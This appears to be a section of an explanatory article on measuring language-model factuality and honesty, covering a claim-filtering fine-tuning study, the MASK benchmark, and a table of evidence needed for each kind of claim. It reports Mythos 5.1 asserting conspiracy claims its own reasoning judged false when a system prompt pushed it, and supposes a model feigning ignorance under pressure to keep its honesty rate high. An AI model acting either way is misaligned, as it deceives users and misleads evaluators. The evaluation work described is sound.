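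Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, use a more careful version with text. To avoid training a model to assert facts it doesn't know, they split each training reply into separate claims and tested the base model on every claim with five questions, sampling two answers to each. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it. Requiring success on more than one question guards against wording that gives the answer away. For Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge counted as known. They then removed the rest of these claims from the replies and trained the model on what was left.

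The result was tested with requests for biographies of 500 people. One of the measures, FActScore, is the average share of claims in each reply that a source supports. It counts a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused all 500 requests would score 100.

| Training | Refusals | Supported claims in total | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4 | 5,061 | 34.1 |
| Fine-tuning with "unknown" claims removed | 252 | 2,561 | 76.4 |

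The 252 refusals contribute about 50 of the 76.4 points. In the biographies the model did write, roughly 52% of claims had support on average. That is still better than ordinary fine-tuning achieved, but some of the improvement may have come from declining to write about the hardest people. Becker and colleagues attribute the higher score to a more conservative model and warn against reading it as better factual writing at equal coverage. They also found that the new refusals in this test were almost all about people for whom the ordinary model had made things up, which is decent evidence that the caution was justified.

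Both labels make sense for training, because a model that can't reliably produce a fact shouldn't assert it, whatever the reason. But neither should be treated as a finding about what the model has stored or what its developer trained it on. "Not reliably recalled" would be a more accurate name than "unknown". The difference could be large for leading models, which often need extra reasoning to recall facts they have stored. A model trained to refuse every such question might keep refusing even when reasoning would have given it the answer.

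### Honesty is a separate measurement

A model can be honest and wrong. Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk in Manchester. If a model believes the gig was at another Manchester club and names that club every time somebody asks, it is mistaken but hasn't misrepresented its belief. Now suppose a model names the Boardwalk when asked plainly, but names a rival club when a system prompt tells it to promote that club. This model has contradicted its own belief, and an evaluator can see this by comparing the two answers, without an answer key or the training corpus.

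MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a benchmark for the second kind of case. It compares what a model asserts under pressure from the user or the system prompt with what it indicates it believes without that pressure. The honesty rate is the share of prompts on which the model doesn't contradict that belief. The belief doesn't have to be true, despite the word "Knowledge" in the benchmark's name.

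Anthropic ran the public version on Mythos 5.1 with 904 prompts and found a lower honesty rate than for the other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. The lower rate was mostly due to the system prompt. When the prompt steered it towards conspiracy theories, Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning identified the claims as false and gave their low harm as part of the reason for going along with them.

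More training data about the moon landing would not fix the drop in the model's honesty rate. The same model had one of the best net scores for factual questions of any Claude model, so honesty rates and factual scores can move in different directions. Some people might also see writing a conspiracy theory on request as closer to fiction than to lying, which makes the drop harder to interpret than a single honesty rate suggests.

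MASK is not much help with abstentions, because its honesty rate counts contradictions, and "I don't know" doesn't directly contradict the belief that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. A model could probably keep a high rate by claiming not to know whenever it was under pressure. To test for this, an evaluator would ask each question plainly several times, then ask it again with a prompt that gives the model a reason to avoid answering. If the model confidently names the Boardwalk every time it is asked plainly but says it doesn't know when given a reason to avoid answering, its abstention is false.

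The 72 withheld answers in the example show that the model could have been more useful. Only those it was confident in raise a question about its honesty.

### The evidence each claim requires

| Claim | Evidence required | Is the training corpus needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right on a given share of the questions | Its replies and a reliable answer key | No |
| Its stated confidence can be taken at face value | A confidence for each answer, the calibration error, and a measure of whether right answers get higher confidence | No |
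| It is more reliable than another model | The risk of both models at the same coverage | No |
| It was right to abstain at threshold *t* | An estimate of its chance of being right if it had answered | No |
| It withheld an answer | Forced answers and a measured rate of lucky guesses | No |
| It asserted something it didn't believe | Its answer to a plain question and its statement under pressure | No |
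| It falsely claimed not to know | Consistent, confident answers to the plain question, and an abstention under other conditions | No |
| It stored a fact but couldn't recall it | Failure on ordinary questions and success in completing a source page, with guessing ruled out | No |
| It never stored the fact | Failed completions from several pages, and a measured rate at which the test misses stored facts | No, and finding the fact there wouldn't settle it |
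| It never saw the fact | A date or an invented name that rules the fact out, or a thorough search of everything the developer trained it on | Yes, unless the date or name settles it |
| It saw the fact and failed to learn it | The fact in the training text, and evidence that the model didn't store it | Yes; a stand-in corpus can only make exposure more or less likely |
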